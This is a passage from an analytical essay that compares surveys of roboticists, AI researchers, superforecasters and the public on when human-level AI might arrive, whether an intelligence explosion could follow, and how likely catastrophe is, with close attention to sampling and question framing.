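| Occupations at risk, out of 70 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |

The roboticists' date for a 10 per cent chance is two years earlier than the AI experts' date. If working with robots made people more sceptical in general, we would expect the roboticists' dates to be later in all three rows. The roboticists may have been less certain, which would spread their dates out in both directions, but the gaps are too small to support even that.

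### What a four-year gap is worth

Nobody actually answered 2061 or 2065. People had to choose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated each median by interpolating between the two nearest dates. Suppose that 40 per cent of a group answer 2050 or earlier, and 60 per cent answer 2075 or earlier. The median person is then halfway between the two, so the estimate is halfway through the 25 years:

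2050 + 25 × (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 2062.5

This assumes that the people who chose 2075 had dates in mind spread evenly between 2050 and 2075. They may instead have rounded to the nearest option, so some of them meant 2080. Both groups' medians would then be too early, but the gap between them would change little.

The bigger problem is that a few people can move the result by years. In the example, 20 percentage points cover 25 years, so each point is worth 1.25 years. If three of the 101 roboticists had chosen a date after 2075 instead of one by 2050, their median would have been nearly four years later, which is about the gap between the two professions.

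If the samples of 101 and 200 people were random, the difference between the two groups' shares would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, or about 15 years at 1.25 years per point. Roboticists could therefore expect HLMI anywhere from about 11 years sooner than AI experts to about 19 years later. Walsh reports no significance test for the dates and writes only that there was little to distinguish the two groups.

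Reducing the margin to four years would take about 14 times as many people, or roughly 1,400 roboticists and 2,800 AI researchers. That would hardly be worth the trouble, because a four-year difference in forecasts for the 2060s doesn't matter much. The survey is more useful as evidence against a large difference. If the samples were at all representative, roboticists as a whole are unlikely to be 30 years more pessimistic than AI researchers.

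The dates for a 90 per cent chance are harder to interpret, because interpolation needs a date on each side and "after 2100" has no end date. Walsh must have assumed one to arrive at 2118 and 2109, but he doesn't say which. Suppose 45 per cent of a group answer 2100 or earlier and 30 per cent answer "after 2100". The median is then 2108 if that last option ends in 2150, but 2117 if it ends in 2200.

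He presumably used the same end date for both groups, so the assumption didn't create the nine-year gap between them. But it did determine the gap's size, since halving the assumed period after 2100 would also halve the gap. We can safely conclude only that the median member of each group answered "after 2100".

### Jobs at risk

The questions about jobs are a better test because each person answered 70 of them. Walsh took the occupations from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at risk of automation. A small group of economists and machine-learning researchers had sorted these 70 occupations by hand at a workshop in Oxford and judged 37 to be at risk. Frey and Osborne then used the results to train a program that classified 702 occupations. Walsh wanted to know whether larger groups would sort the 70 the same way.

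On average, roboticists thought 29.0 occupations were at risk in the next two decades, compared with 31.1 for AI experts. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.096).

Roboticists may well still be slightly more cautious than AI experts, because a survey of this size had only about one chance in three of detecting a true difference of two occupations, though it had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of four. But opinions varied so much within each group that someone's profession would be a poor guide to their views. A randomly chosen roboticist would name fewer occupations than a randomly chosen AI expert only about 56 per cent of the time.

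Roboticists would be most likely to stand out on manual jobs, such as cooking or repair work. They might have been much more doubtful than AI researchers that those jobs were at risk of automation, and less doubtful about office work, but the totals would not show this. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* combines the two expert groups in its breakdown by occupation, so it shows only that experts were less worried than readers about certain professional jobs. For example, 12 per cent of experts and 39 per cent of readers thought economists were at risk.

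Both expert groups differed from the readers by five to eight occupations, and by more than 20 years on the date for an even chance of HLMI. These gaps were far larger than those between the two expert groups. Walsh concluded that the public expected progress too soon, and that technical obstacles might give society longer to prepare than people feared. But the readers were not a random sample of the public. They had just read an article about Libratus, a program that had beaten top poker players, and the article also mentioned Frey and Osborne's report. The readers' median of 37 occupations at risk matches the number in Frey and Osborne's study. This may be a coincidence, but reading about a machine beating people is likely to make readers expect it to happen more often.

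Walsh reports responses from 548 readers, but his results for occupations cover only 473, and AI Impacts could not find an explanation for the difference. Perhaps the other 75 gave up before they had sorted all 70 occupations.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Walsh asked about human-level AI, not a singularity. A roboticist who answered 2065 might have expected an intelligence explosion soon afterwards or never. The survey therefore covers the claims about possibility and timing, but not those about an explosion or catastrophe.

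An earlier survey did ask what would happen next, though it did not separate roboticists from other respondents. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a questionnaire sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom avoided words like "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have made people associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. They introduced a new term, HLMI, and Walsh later borrowed their definition of it.

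They then asked people to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years after that, and within 30 years. They also asked how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be. The last column of the table adds the average probabilities for "on balance bad" and for "extremely bad", which they defined as an existential catastrophe.

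| Group | Replies | Median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers and theorists of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023, 2048, 2080 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| AGI researchers | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022, 2040, 2065 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020, 2050, 2093 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
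| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024, 2050, 2070 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 10% | 75% | 31% |

The bottom row, which people usually quote, is misleading. AGI researchers made up 42 per cent of the respondents because they were the most willing to reply. They had come to a conference about building general intelligence, so it isn't surprising that they thought it achievable fairly soon. The overall median of 2040 is the same as theirs, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050.

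Walsh suspected that this group had made the dates earlier, and expected people who were not focused on AGI to be more cautious. His own experts gave dates about 20 years later than the overall figure. But their dates were also 11 to 15 years later than those of the most-cited authors, few of whom would have called themselves AGI researchers, so enthusiasm for AGI can't explain the whole difference. Part of the difference may come from how the question was asked. Müller and Bostrom let people pick any year up to 5000, whereas Walsh offered no options between 2050 and 2075. Müller and Bostrom also excluded "never" answers from their medians. Only seven people gave that answer for an even chance of HLMI, but 28 gave it for a 90 per cent chance, and counting them would have made the 90 per cent date later.

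The groups disagreed much more about what would follow HLMI. AGI researchers gave superintelligence a 90 per cent chance of arriving within 30 years of HLMI, and the most-cited authors gave it 50 per cent. Nobody thought a jump within two years was likely. The most-cited authors gave it 5 per cent, so they had serious doubts about a sudden explosion of the kind that Kuipers imagined happening over a weekend. But their answers don't amount to dismissing superintelligence. They put an even chance of HLMI at 2050, and an even chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Multiplying the two gives roughly a one in four chance of superintelligence by 2080. (This is only a rough guide, because the medians come from separate questions.)

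A survey like this can easily miss people who think the whole subject is nonsense. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the theorists' conference, refused to fill in what he called a "biased questionnaire". According to Müller and Bostrom, he added that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same way, they picked 28 at random and pressed them by email to answer, and three did. The two who were most-cited authors gave earlier dates than was typical for their group, and the third, a theorist, gave later dates than the theorists' median. Müller and Bostrom correctly concluded that they had found no support for the worry about bias, but three people out of 28 can't tell us much, and the 25 who still refused are the ones most likely to have agreed with Dreyfus.

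Roboticists can't be identified in these results. Of the people who named their main discipline, 107 chose computer science and only six chose another kind of engineering, and a roboticist could belong to either group. But one question comes close to testing whether thinking about bodies makes people pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, partly to see whether people who considered "embodied systems" crucial would expect a longer wait. About 35 per cent of respondents chose embodied systems, and their dates were not noticeably later than anyone else's. This is weak evidence against Winfield's argument as an explanation for late forecasts, since respondents could choose embodied systems without having worked on robots.

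"Robotics" was a separate option on the same list, and only 4 per cent chose it. In 2012, very few AI researchers expected roboticists to supply what was still missing for general intelligence, whatever they thought about the value of having a body.

Scepticism had been common in AI itself a few years earlier. Müller and Bostrom also published votes from a 2006 conference on AI's fiftieth anniversary. Of the 123 voters, 41 per cent said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years.

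### A panel of several professions

A much larger project has compared other professions since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that answers new questions every month. It has more than 300 experts, about 1,400 members of the American public, and 60 superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments). When it began, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

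The four expert groups gave very similar forecasts. The researchers compared every pair of groups on each forecast about the speed of AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons. If profession made no difference, chance would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered all the questions, so one unusually optimistic economist could affect many comparisons. But there was no consistent gap between, for example, economists and computer scientists.

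Economists have a reputation for doubting AI progress, and people in the AI industry for exaggerating it, but the panel's forecasts didn't match either reputation. Although the chief executives of AI companies predict much faster progress than the panel does, they are a few very prominent people, and their industry as a whole is closer to the middle. The panel doesn't separate out roboticists, but Brooks may have given them a similarly misleading reputation.

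Experts disagreed a great deal, but not along professional lines. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between individuals and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. For example, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for at least half of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10 per cent or less.

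The gap between experts and the public depends heavily on which members of the public are asked. The readers Walsh surveyed in 2017 expected faster progress than the experts did, but LEAP's public expected slower progress than its experts in 71 per cent of forecasts and faster progress in only 21 per cent. LEAP's researchers weighted the answers to match the American population, so they are probably a better guide to public opinion than Walsh's sample, who were readers of an article about poker. In the eight years between the surveys, the public may also have come to expect slower progress, or the experts faster progress.

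One of the early questions was about self-driving cars, which are a kind of robot. In late 2024, they made 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips. The median expert predicted that they would make 20 per cent by the end of 2030, while the public predicted 12 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. Superforecasters agreed with experts on most questions and usually predicted less progress when they disagreed, so their caution here was not specific to robots.

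### The dispute over a 23 per cent chance

The panel's best-known early result was wrong as first published. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, announced in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, do years of research in days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. This was one of the early questions closest to the idea of a singularity.

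But the institute had asked for predictions of a vote, not for that probability. It had described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, and asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

A panellist's prediction of the vote can differ quite a lot from her own estimate of the probability. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. She should then predict that "rapid" will get 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 10, or 34 per cent, of the votes. Under the same assumptions, a prediction of 23 per cent would mean she gave rapid progress only a 16 per cent chance. We can't correct the published figure this way because nobody knows what each person assumed about the other panellists. Some probably didn't notice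 the distinction and gave their own probability, as at least one has admitted doing.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. A roboticist who thought this was far too optimistic for 2030 would still have had to treat it as the closest match, and the results would not distinguish that person from someone who expected exactly those robots.

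The institute defended the design by arguing that there is no objective measure of whether progress has been "rapid", so a vote by the panel gives the researchers something to score the forecasts against. It added that asking about the vote encourages people to think about how others will see events, instead of restating their own views. These are reasonable arguments for asking about the vote, but they don't justify reporting the answer as a probability, and the institute corrected its wording within weeks. It could have avoided the problem by asking separately what each panellist believed and how the panel would vote.

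The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and the finding that professions resemble each other doesn't depend on it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) later made another complaint about the institute's summaries, objecting that a blog post about when AI would beat human forecasters left out nuances in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in that subject.

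### What the panel expected by 2026

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking about an intelligence explosion when it surveyed views on AI that helps to develop AI. According to its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the aim was to get forecasts about the mechanism that some experts think will cause an explosion. However, most of the questions it highlights were about possible signs of that mechanism, such as scores on a difficult programming test, hiring by technology companies and the construction of data centres. Someone could answer all of these without revealing whether they believed that AI would keep speeding up its own development. Almost immediately, a new model reached the programming score that the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030.

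The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for AGI from April and May 2026. AGI meant a commercially available system that does at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and superforecasters gave the same figure. If that did happen, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

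The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which has an 80 per cent chance on the experts' estimates. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. Experts put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, which gives a 60 per cent chance by then. The chance therefore reaches 50 per cent around 2057 or 2058. This is only approximate, because it again treats medians from separate questions as one person's beliefs.

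Comparing this date with Walsh's 2061 and 2065 doesn't show that experts brought their forecasts forward by a few years, because the definitions are too different. LEAP's AGI has to beat most professionals, which is harder than matching a typical person, but it doesn't have to do physical work. For a roboticist, this difference could easily outweigh any change of opinion over nine years.

The panel can measure changes of opinion more reliably when it asks the same people the same question twice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that this may help researchers distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average for experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and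 for superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. These small rises hide larger individual changes in both directions. Most people hardly changed their forecasts, but 15 per cent raised them by more than a point and 11 per cent lowered them by more than a point.

The panel thought catastrophe much less likely than Müller and Bostrom's respondents did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimate of an AI-related catastrophe as 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average of 18 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome, but that was for the long run and assumed that HLMI would exist, so a person could consistently give both answers.

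In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared recent predictions with events and found that agreement between professions doesn't make their forecasts right.

### The missing comparison

No known survey from 2025 or 2026 separates roboticists from AI researchers. LEAP has devoted one of its monthly sets of questions to robotics, but it does not label roboticists as a separate group. It counts any roboticists on its panel as computer scientists or industry staff.

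Another survey shows that specialisation can matter a great deal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares AI safety researchers with academics and engineers. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, while the other two groups averaged 3.27 and 3.57. These gaps are far larger than any between Walsh's two groups of experts.

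The likely reason is that many people go into AI safety because they are already worried. Similarly, the AGI researchers in 2012 had chosen a field whose purpose was to build general intelligence. Roboticists have less reason to choose their field based on their views about superintelligence. A student can go into robotics out of a love of machines, so we shouldn't expect roboticists to have unusual opinions about superintelligence merely because of who joins the field.

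That may have changed since 2017 if believers in rapid software progress have been leaving robotics for AI companies. Walsh's survey took place before large language models existed, so we can't use it to determine whether the remaining roboticists have become more sceptical.

A new survey could detect big differences between the two groups without being very large. Its organizers would need to sample both groups at random from recent conferences, report how many people declined, and ask separately about software and physical work. They should also ask how much faster progress would become if AI could do all the work of an AI researcher, which neither Walsh nor LEAP's date forecasts covered.

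## What large surveys of AI researchers found

Since 2016, several surveys have asked AI researchers about superintelligence and its dangers, and the largest had thousands of respondents. They provide a baseline for what AI researchers in general thought, but none sampled roboticists separately, so they can't show whether roboticists are unusually sceptical. Their questions are worded so differently that two of the surveys seem to contradict each other about whether researchers fear human extinction.

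### Etzioni's poll of 2016

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, thought that Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a misleading picture of expert opinion. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers whom the society has honoured for their work, and 80 replied (41 per cent). The poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought we would achieve it. They answered:

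- **In the next 10 years:** nobody.
- **In the next 10 to 25 years:** 7.5 per cent (6 people).
- **In more than 25 years:** 67.5 per cent (54 people).
- **Never:** 25 per cent (20 people).

Etzioni added the last two figures together and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 per cent of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. According to the article's headline, experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

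The option "in more than 25 years" is far too broad to support this. Even Kurzweil could have chosen it, since his date for the singularity, 2045, was 29 years away, and Chalmers and Brooks gave later dates. The 20 "never" answers are more informative, because the people who gave them ruled out superintelligence altogether, which Brooks does not.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They objected that people can worry about superintelligence without believing it is imminent, so a late date is no evidence that they are wrong. Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Bostrom had also written that the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early. Etzioni had not asked about risk, so his poll couldn't support a headline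 about threats.

The poll is decent evidence for the narrower claim that few senior AI researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence by 2041. This fits the views of the most-cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed, who gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2050 and doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly.

### The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run much more detailed surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results for 2022 and 2023 and compares them with a very similar survey from 2016. Invitations to all three surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The first two covered NeurIPS and ICML, and the third added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and a machine-learning journal.

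| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Technology advancing dramatically faster 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
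| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

These surveys use the strict definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) applies the same test to whole occupations. Both definitions cover what would be feasible, whether or not employers would adopt it.

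None of the venues specialises in robotics. Roboticists could take part only if they also published in mainstream AI, as many who work on robot learning do. People who design grippers or control systems were much less likely to be invited.

The dates come from an average of all the respondents' forecasts, not from a typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to them. They then averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. If one person gives HLMI a 90 per cent chance by 2047 and another gives it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, so their combined date is 2047 even though neither of them thinks the odds are even.

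The wording of the question also changed the forecasts substantially. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to reach given probabilities, such as 50 per cent. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI by given dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. Both versions ask about the same belief, so the difference is purely a framing effect. This 17-year difference is more than four times the gap Walsh found between roboticists and AI experts, which is another reason not to read much into that gap.

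The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, most likely because ChatGPT and its successors came out between the two surveys and changed researchers' minds. The framing effect doesn't explain the shift, because both surveys used both versions of the question, and even the later of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. The new venues don't seem to explain it either, since their authors' opinions were similar to those of NeurIPS and ICML authors. The forecast had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so researchers' timelines can change little for years and then shift sharply.

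*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reported that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years sooner than the others. A comparison of two professions could therefore be misleading if one sample included more people educated in Asia.

### Even odds on an intelligence explosion

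Three of the questions were about what would happen after HLMI. In one, respondents judged how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times faster. The median answer in all three surveys was "about even", which covered probabilities from 41 to 60 per cent.

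Of the other two questions, one asked how likely global technological progress was to become dramatically faster after HLMI, and the other asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions. Both asked for the probability within two years and within 30 years of HLMI. The table above gives the medians. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but considered it a substantial possibility.

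This is very different from the "overall skepticism" of the AAAI panel in 2009. An AI researcher who gives the intelligence explosion argument even odds can't consistently call it science fiction. But most respondents thought the sudden version that Kuipers imagined was unlikely, giving vastly superhuman AI only a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years of HLMI.

Respondents gave a tenfold speedup in technological progress even odds within five years, but vastly superhuman AI only a 60 per cent chance within 30. They may have thought that technology could accelerate without any machine being much cleverer than a person, for example if a company could run a million copies of a good human-level engineer.

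The answers hardly changed over seven years, even though the expected date of HLMI moved by more than a decade. Perhaps researchers took the new language models as evidence about when human-level AI would arrive, but not about what it would do next. But medians of this kind are also slow to move, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose that out of 100 people, 35 answer below 10 per cent, 30 answer exactly 10 per cent and 35 answer above it. If 14 of those below 10 per cent raise their answers above it, the median is still 10 per cent.

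Another result is less favourable to a software explosion. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each input. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. If researchers' effort matters relatively little, adding a huge workforce of AI researchers would help less than Good argued. However, Grace and colleagues suspected that many respondents had misunderstood the question, because too many answered that progress would have stopped completely or not slowed at all.

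### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In the 2023 survey, researchers put an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation (FAOL) 69 years later than an even chance of machines being able to do every task (HLMI). This makes little sense if respondents took the definitions literally. An electrician's job consists of tasks such as reading plans, drilling holes, pulling cable and calming customers. If machines can do all of these better and more cheaply than people, they can do the job, or very nearly. FAOL should therefore arrive before HLMI or soon after it. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys.

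Most people who gave a date for HLMI did not give one for FAOL, so they never had to reconcile the two. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they list several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases could easily make complete automation seem further away. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

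The last possibility is the most relevant to robotics. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues thought that people might picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Someone who works at a computer may well read "task" and think of summarising a document. If this were the main cause of the 69-year gap, the gap would be a rough measure of how much longer AI researchers expected robot bodies to take than software, and they would agree with Brooks about hands.

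Other answers in the survey don't fit this explanation well. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, or by around 2040. They thought it would take longer for AI to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years), prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals (22 years) or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics (27 years). Wiring a house involves ladders, awkward spaces and flexible cable, so people who thought physical work was uniquely difficult should have put it last.

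The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated fit the same pattern. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media (39). Healthcare includes physical work, but construction and repair did not make the top five. Many respondents seem to have named a job like their own, perhaps because they knew its difficulties better than anyone else, or because they found it hard to imagine a machine replacing them.

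This is nearly the reverse of Moravec's paradox. It also contradicts Chan and colleagues, who expect AI research to be automated before most other work. The order matters because automating AI research would start an intelligence explosion. If AI research were among the last jobs to be automated, machines would have taken over most other work before an explosion could begin, so it would be much less surprising.

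The 2116 date is also very uncertain. It was 93 years away, but half of the respondents usually gave probabilities for only the next 50 years, so the date depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond that period. A small change in their answers could move it by decades, which may be why the forecast went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116.

A third estimate came from asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If an area had covered 20 per cent in five years, for example, the remaining 80 per cent would take another 20 years at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This method assumes a steady pace, although 60 per cent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17 per cent said it had been slower.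 But the median respondent had worked in the area for just five years, a short period for judging a trend.

So the 2116 date is poor evidence that AI researchers expected robots to take another century. Testing that would require separate questions about physical and non-physical tasks, both with the same introduction.

### Researchers' worries in their own words

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues that surveys asking researchers for probabilities hide the diversity of their opinions. The team, based at University College London, listed people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them and kept 4,260 completed questionnaires for analysis. They believe this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They took names from papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision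 and language, but not from the archive's robotics category.

The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 replies into 51 categories, giving each reply up to three. The most common were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent). About 126 replies (3.4 per cent) mentioned existential risk, fewer than the 5.1 per cent that mentioned hype.

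O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a correction to media and policymakers' focus on extinction, and as a sign that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence. In a popular article titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not."

The question can't show how likely researchers thought extinction was, because it asked them to choose only the thing that worried them most. If 100 researchers each thought AI had a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and was certain to spread misinformation, all 100 might write "misinformation" because it is already happening. The survey would then find that nobody put extinction first, even though every one of them gave it a probability that most people would find alarming if it were the chance of their plane crashing.

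The results also depend on how the team grouped the answers. Alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) were separate categories, though all three are close to what people mean by the dangers of superintelligence. Adding them to existential risk gives up to 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use, though some replies may be in more than one category. It would be just as fair to combine malicious use with misuse, which gives up to 20.5 per cent, so fears about how people will use AI were still clearly more common than fears of AI itself.

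About half of the same respondents (51 per cent) agreed that AGI was inevitable, which is a more dramatic expectation than the word "normal" suggests. Another 24 per cent disagreed, and the rest did neither. The team didn't define AGI, so some of those who agreed may have had something modest in mind. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent against 1 per cent) and much less likely to name hype (2 per cent against 10 per cent).

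The survey team also cites a theory from the sociology of science that those closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. The team thinks its results support the related idea that "distance lends enchantment". If so, roboticists' doubts about robots would be an ordinary result of familiarity. But in the survey's main comparison, the researchers were less doubtful about AI than the public. Only 9 per cent of them thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in an official survey from 2023. A proper test of the theory would compare researchers who build AI systems with researchers in neighbouring fields.

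### How the question changes the answer

The Expert Survey seems to show the opposite. In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, such as human extinction. On narrower questions about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, the share was 41 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording. The table compares these results with others on similar subjects.

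| What researchers had to do | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the one thing that most worried them about AI | 2024 | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Rate how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved | 2023 | 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for false information |
| Agree or disagree that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 2022 | 36% agreed |
| Divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI | 2023 | 38% gave "extremely bad" at least 10% |
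| Give the chance that people's inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 2023 | 51% gave at least 10% |

The second row largely removes the contradiction. When Grace and colleagues asked about concern instead of probability, respondents were most concerned about false information, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79 per cent), and then by dangerous groups making powerful weapons and authoritarian rulers controlling their people (73 per cent each). The University College London team got a similar ranking. Both surveys are consistent with many researchers thinking extinction is possible but worrying more about things that seem likelier or nearer.

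The third row comes from a survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite. Each person answering an agree-or-disagree question has to decide how likely something must be to count as plausible, so two people who both put the chance at 3 per cent could give opposite answers.

Asking for percentages can also distort answers about unlikely outcomes. People who have to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes tend to give each one some probability, and few write down a fraction of 1 per cent. A researcher who thinks the true chance is one in 10,000 but answers in whole numbers has to choose between zero, which seems overconfident, and 1 per cent, which is a hundred times too high.

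The Forecasting Research Institute tested how the format of the question affected answers from members of the public. When it asked for the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was a few per cent. When it asked for the chance as "1 in X" odds and gave the odds of some rare events for comparison, the median fell far below one in a million. People clearly didn't have a settled probability in mind. AI researchers work with small numbers more often and would probably change their answers less, but a median of 5 per cent still shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

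Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey on similar grounds. It objected that the framing of the extinction questions promoted the idea of an existential threat, and it linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on such threats. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told the magazine that he had declined to fill in the questionnaire after reading it, because many questions came from the perspective of people who expect doom. O'Donovan and colleagues add that the survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future.

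Grace and colleagues say they took significant steps to limit bias. They report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that differently worded questions about extinction produced similar answers, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent. They also warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

The second check doesn't answer the magazine's objection, because every version of the question mentioned extinction. Comparing the versions therefore can't show whether mentioning it raises respondents' estimates. The complaint that the survey hides disagreement is weaker, because there is a lot of it in the results. For example, 64 per cent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The backers' interests may explain why they asked about extinction, but don't show that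 the answers are wrong.

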